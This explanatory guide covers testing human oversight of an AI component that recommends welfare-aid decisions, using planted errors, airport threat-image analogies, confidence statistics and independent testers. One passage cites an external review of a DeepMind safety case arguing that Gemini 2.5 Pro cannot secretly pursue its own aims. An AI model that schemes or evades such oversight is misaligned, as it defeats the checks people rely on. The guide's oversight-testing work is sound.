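Some objectives have no agreed right answer to measure against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. The office could decide in advance to compare how often the component wrongly refuses qualified applicants from each district. Someone with a different idea of fairness can then at least see what the office tested.

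### Making a planted error

A planted error is useful only if the tester is certain of the right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgements in science, lists steps that an office can adapt:

1. Choose an old application and establish the right answer without the component. An application that an appeal has settled is a good choice.
2. Keep a verified copy.
3. Make one known change. Here, the recommendation becomes "refuse", with last year's tax record as the reason.
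4. Give the case to some caseworkers with their normal instructions, and to others with a request to look for an error.
5. Have them recalculate the figures and name the page that contradicts the recommendation.
6. Record which documents they could see and how long they took.

The fourth step helps explain a failure. If caseworkers find the error only when somebody tells them to look, they know the rules but are not checking carefully enough, perhaps because they lack time. If they miss it even then, they need training or better information.

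The test also has to include correct recommendations. Otherwise a caseworker who overrides everything gets a perfect score. The planted errors should vary too, because fifty outdated tax records would not show whether caseworkers can spot other kinds of error.

In the redesigned review, a second caseworker settles disagreements, so the office should count a planted error as corrected only if the final decision is right.

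### Planted errors in live work

A separate test is hard to keep both short and realistic. At the component's real error rate of 5%, caseworkers would have to spend about 140 hours reading 280 files to encounter 14 errors. If half the files contain an error, 28 files are enough, but errors that frequent keep caseworkers more alert than they would be at work. Planting errors among real cases avoids this problem.

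In its guide, AESIA advises providers to make the forced-error mode, which plants errors for people to catch, available only in test environments, because an error planted in live work could cause a real one. Deployers would use the mode before launch and for training. In one of the guide's examples, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice this and enter the right amount.

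Airports test whether security officers notice threats by showing them artificial ones. The idea is older than airport security. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted suggestions that artificial signals could improve the work of people monitoring radar. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe the airport version in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it, and the officer gets feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers who detect too few of these threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

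The EDPS recommends the same idea for keeping the overseers of automated decisions attentive. The best evidence for it concerns measuring performance. In a study from the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 officers at a European airport had seen over four years. Officers' detection rates for these threats predicted how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Scores became reasonably reliable (0.7, where 1 is perfectly consistent) after about 100 inserted threats per officer, but only if the threats were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them.

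The evidence that the method also makes officers better at their job is weaker. Riz à Porta and colleagues infer that it does from research showing that feedback improves motivation and performance.

An inserted threat also has to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 images from their own airport. In 34% of the images, the threat was badly placed or the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. If officers learn to recognise fakes, their scores are a poor measure of how well they detect real threats. The aid office would have the same problem if its planted applications all came from people with no earlier contact with it.

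The results also have to be collected. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told a US Senate committee that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no results from inserted threats in the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports, the function that inserts the threats had been off for a long time because it didn't work with new X-ray machines.

The two practices differ mainly in what happens after a miss. Missing a bomb that exists only on a screen endangers no one, whereas missing a wrong recommendation in a real woman's file can lead to her being refused aid, so AESIA's advice is right for real applications. But the aid office can copy the airports by planting fictitious applications. These would be altered copies of settled cases, and the software would block any payment or letter.

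This leaves smaller risks. The block could fail, so the office has to test it first. Caseworkers might dismiss something odd in a real file as part of the test, so they should treat every file as real until the software labels it as a test. The office should also tell them that some applications are planted, but not which ones.

Reviewing fifty planted applications a year would take about 50 hours, including second reviews. If each takes an hour to prepare, the total is 100 hours, or 1.3% of the office's 7,800 annual review hours. Fifty applications are enough to test the review as a whole. Scoring each of the five caseworkers as reliably as airport officers are scored would take 500, so the office shouldn't use the results to rank caseworkers.

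### How many cases are enough

Suppose the review corrects all 14 planted errors. If its true correction rate were only 80%, the chance of correcting all 14 would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Because this is below 5%, the office can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 80%. More generally, if the review corrects all *n* planted errors, the office can say with the same confidence that the true rate is above the *n*th root of 0.05.

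Correcting 45 of 50 gives an estimate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. If the office only wants to know the minimum, this result also shows a rate just above 80%. The two tests therefore support almost the same claim, but a good review is much more likely to pass the longer one:

| True share of errors corrected | Chance of 14 out of 14 | Chance of at least 45 out of 50 |
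|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 5% |
| 82% | 6% | 9% |
| 90% | 23% | 62% |
| 95% | 49% | 96% |

If the two caseworkers' mistakes are unrelated, the redesigned review corrects 45 of 55 wrong refusals, or 82%, on the office's assumptions. It would almost certainly fail either test. The head of the office can improve the review or accept a lower minimum. For example, correcting 41 of 50 would show a rate above 70%, and the review would have a 59% chance of doing so. But if she accepts that minimum, she has to defend a standard that could leave 16 or 17 families a month wrongly refused instead of 11.

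A few drills provide even less evidence. Four successful halts in a year show only that the procedure works more than 47% of the time. The office can test the technical part, which stops the component and the mailing queue, hundreds of times in a test environment. It can't test the caseworker who has to notice the alert that often, so it should hold the drills at awkward times, such as late on a Friday.

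To check for rare errors, the office can review a random sample of finished decisions. If it finds no errors in 300 decisions, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample without errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

This sample would take 150 hours, almost a quarter of the office's monthly review time, and the result has limits:

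- It assumes that whoever checks the decisions notices every error. If they notice only 70%, the upper limit rises to about 1.4%.
- It may hide a problem in a small group. About 30 of the 300 applicants would have reported a recent job loss, and finding no errors among them shows only that their error rate is below about 10%.
- The decisions have already taken effect. EDPS points out that sampling can reveal harm too late, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case.

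### Why override rates mislead

An override rate is much cheaper to obtain, because the software already records it. But it says little about the quality of a review. All three of these reviewers override 100 of the 2,000 recommendations, so they all agree with the component 95% of the time:

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 0 |
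| Right in half of all overrides | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides 100 cases at random | 5 | 95 | 190 |

The random reviewer catches about five errors because about 5% of the recommendations in any random selection are wrong. The office would be better off without this reviewer, since accepting every recommendation leaves only 100 wrong decisions. Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, because caseworkers could meet it by overriding at random.

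The same problem affects a well-known figure from Spain. The Interior Ministry's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again, and this estimate influences how much police protection she gets. EDPS writes that an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), cites a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona for this figure rather than measuring it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces the figure to a 2014 study and reports that officers could raise the score by hand if they saw a higher risk.

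Officers agree with the system 95% of the time. Eticas concludes that they treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their decision to the system. They may well do so, but the agreement rate isn't enough to establish it. Suppose the score is too low in 5% of cases and right in the rest. Officers who raised exactly those scores would correct every error and still agree with the system 95% of the time. If they raised a random 5% instead, the agreement rate would be the same, but nearly every woman whose score was too low would get too little protection.

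Eticas also mentions a suggestion that officers question the score less when they have more work. That would be a stronger warning sign, because a heavier workload doesn't make the scores more accurate.

Later events can't easily settle the matter, because if a woman suffers no further violence, her risk may have been low or her protection may have worked. It would be better to have experienced officers assess a sample of the same files without seeing the score. Where they disagreed with the score, investigators could check whether the original officers had noticed the problem. Investigators could also use training files in which they had planted scores based on incomplete answers. For the aid office, where the rules usually provide a right answer, the rates RAIR and RSR separately measure how often caseworkers accept good advice and resist bad advice.

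### Reconstructing past decisions

To test traceability, the office gives an outsider the records of 20 past decisions and asks the six questions that a reader must be able to answer using a decision record, ranging from what data the component used to what happened afterwards. The outsider may read the manual but not ask the caseworkers, because they might have left by the time of a real appeal. If the outsider succeeds in all 20 cases, the office can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 86%. With 19 successes, that lower bound falls to 78%.

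The office has to select the 20 cases at random from the whole period for which it keeps records. Last week's decisions are the easiest to reconstruct, because the same version of the component is still running and nobody has changed the tax database. The office can add difficult cases, such as a reversed refusal or a decision made on the day of an update, but it shouldn't count them in the percentage.

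A reconstruction can also be convincing but wrong, as it could be in the woman's case without the list of opened pages. The office therefore needs something to compare the answers with. During the year, an observer could sit with a caseworker for a few randomly chosen decisions and store a sealed account of each. The office can also use the payment and mailing systems to check what happened after a decision.

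At two hours per case, the test takes 40 hours, most of it the outsider's time. Failures are often easy to fix if the office finds them early. For example, if the outsider can't tell which income figure the component received, the provider can add a field to the log, but nobody can add it to last year's records.

### Who should test

The provider should test the component and supply the forced-error mode, but it shouldn't mark the caseworkers' answers, because it benefits if they pass. The office has the same conflict of interest.

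Experience at US airports suggests that it matters who runs the tests. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs most US airport screening, had local staff send people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. In the 2015 fiscal year, it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. According to Grover, officers did worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones. Officers may have recognised the local testers, but the agency was still looking for the cause when she testified, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

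VioGén shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get access to a system. Eticas found that most studies of VioGén came from researchers who had helped to develop it, or from people who worked for the ministry or police or had an interest in them. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, but the offer did not lead to one. It therefore had to rely on public information and interviews, and it acknowledges that these methods could not give conclusive results.

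External review also takes time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind argued in the safety case that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four months of work in total. They found new concerns that affected how far anyone could rely on the argument, and they warn that developers who assess their own systems are prone to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives.

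The aid office can't afford that every year, but it could exchange testers with a neighbouring office. Caseworkers there know the benefit rules and have no stake in the result. They would choose the cases, keep the answers secret and do the marking. Laux wants to build distrust of overseers into institutions. That distrust should extend to testers, so the two offices should change partners every few years.

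### When to test again

A test result goes out of date when the conditions change. The same review of DeepMind's safety case recommends that such a case state how long it is valid and why, and what would make it invalid sooner. Langer and colleagues leave open whether organisations should retest after every update or change of staff. Repeating everything each time would be wasteful, so the aid office can match the test to the change:

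- **A new version of the component or new data:** planted errors in the test environment before launch. AESIA also advises special attention at these times.
- **New benefit rules or a new screen:** planted errors that involve whatever has changed.
- **Two new caseworkers within a year, or less time per file:** planted errors and unaided cases.
- **A new provider, log format or storage system:** reconstruction of decisions from before and after the change.
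- **A serious error that an applicant discovers first:** whichever test should have revealed it.

According to the table of contents from DIN, the draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on reviewing oversight assignments. Regular reviews may therefore become part of standard practice.

Between tests, the office can track how long errors go undiscovered. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for companies that use AI in their own research. The companies would check random samples of AI-generated work and report the share with defects and the time until somebody found them, grouped by severity. In the aid office, a fault that causes families to be wrongly refused for twelve weeks is a reason to retest the monitoring, even if caseworkers later correct every refusal.

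### What to do after a failure

Before the test, the office should decide who will act on a failure and by when. Grover reported that the US agency didn't track whether anyone carried out the recommendations from its covert tests. *Aviation Security*, a later review by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that the tests had improved but that the agency still needed to address the weaknesses they revealed.

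The right response depends on the failure. If caseworkers find planted errors only when they know to look for them, the office should redesign the review, since repeating the old training would probably achieve little. It could, for example, give caseworkers more time or show the tax year on the first screen.

If caseworkers keep missing one kind of error, the office can narrow the component's use. It could stop the component from making recommendations for the 200 or so applicants a month who report a recent job loss. Caseworkers already review the refusals in this group, so they would review about 120 more applications a month, which would take 60 hours.

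After either change, the office needs a new test with new cases. It can't repeat the test until the review passes, because a review that corrects only 80% of errors has a 5% chance of passing the 50-case test in a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The office should therefore report every attempt and retest only after changing something.

If the review still fails, or a fault could do serious harm before anyone can repair it, the office should withdraw the component. Withdrawing it would also harm applicants, because 700 more families would be waiting at the end of the first month. The office would need another 350 hours a month to prevent this backlog. The head of the office should arrange access to those hours before the test, because without them she will be under pressure to call almost any result a pass.
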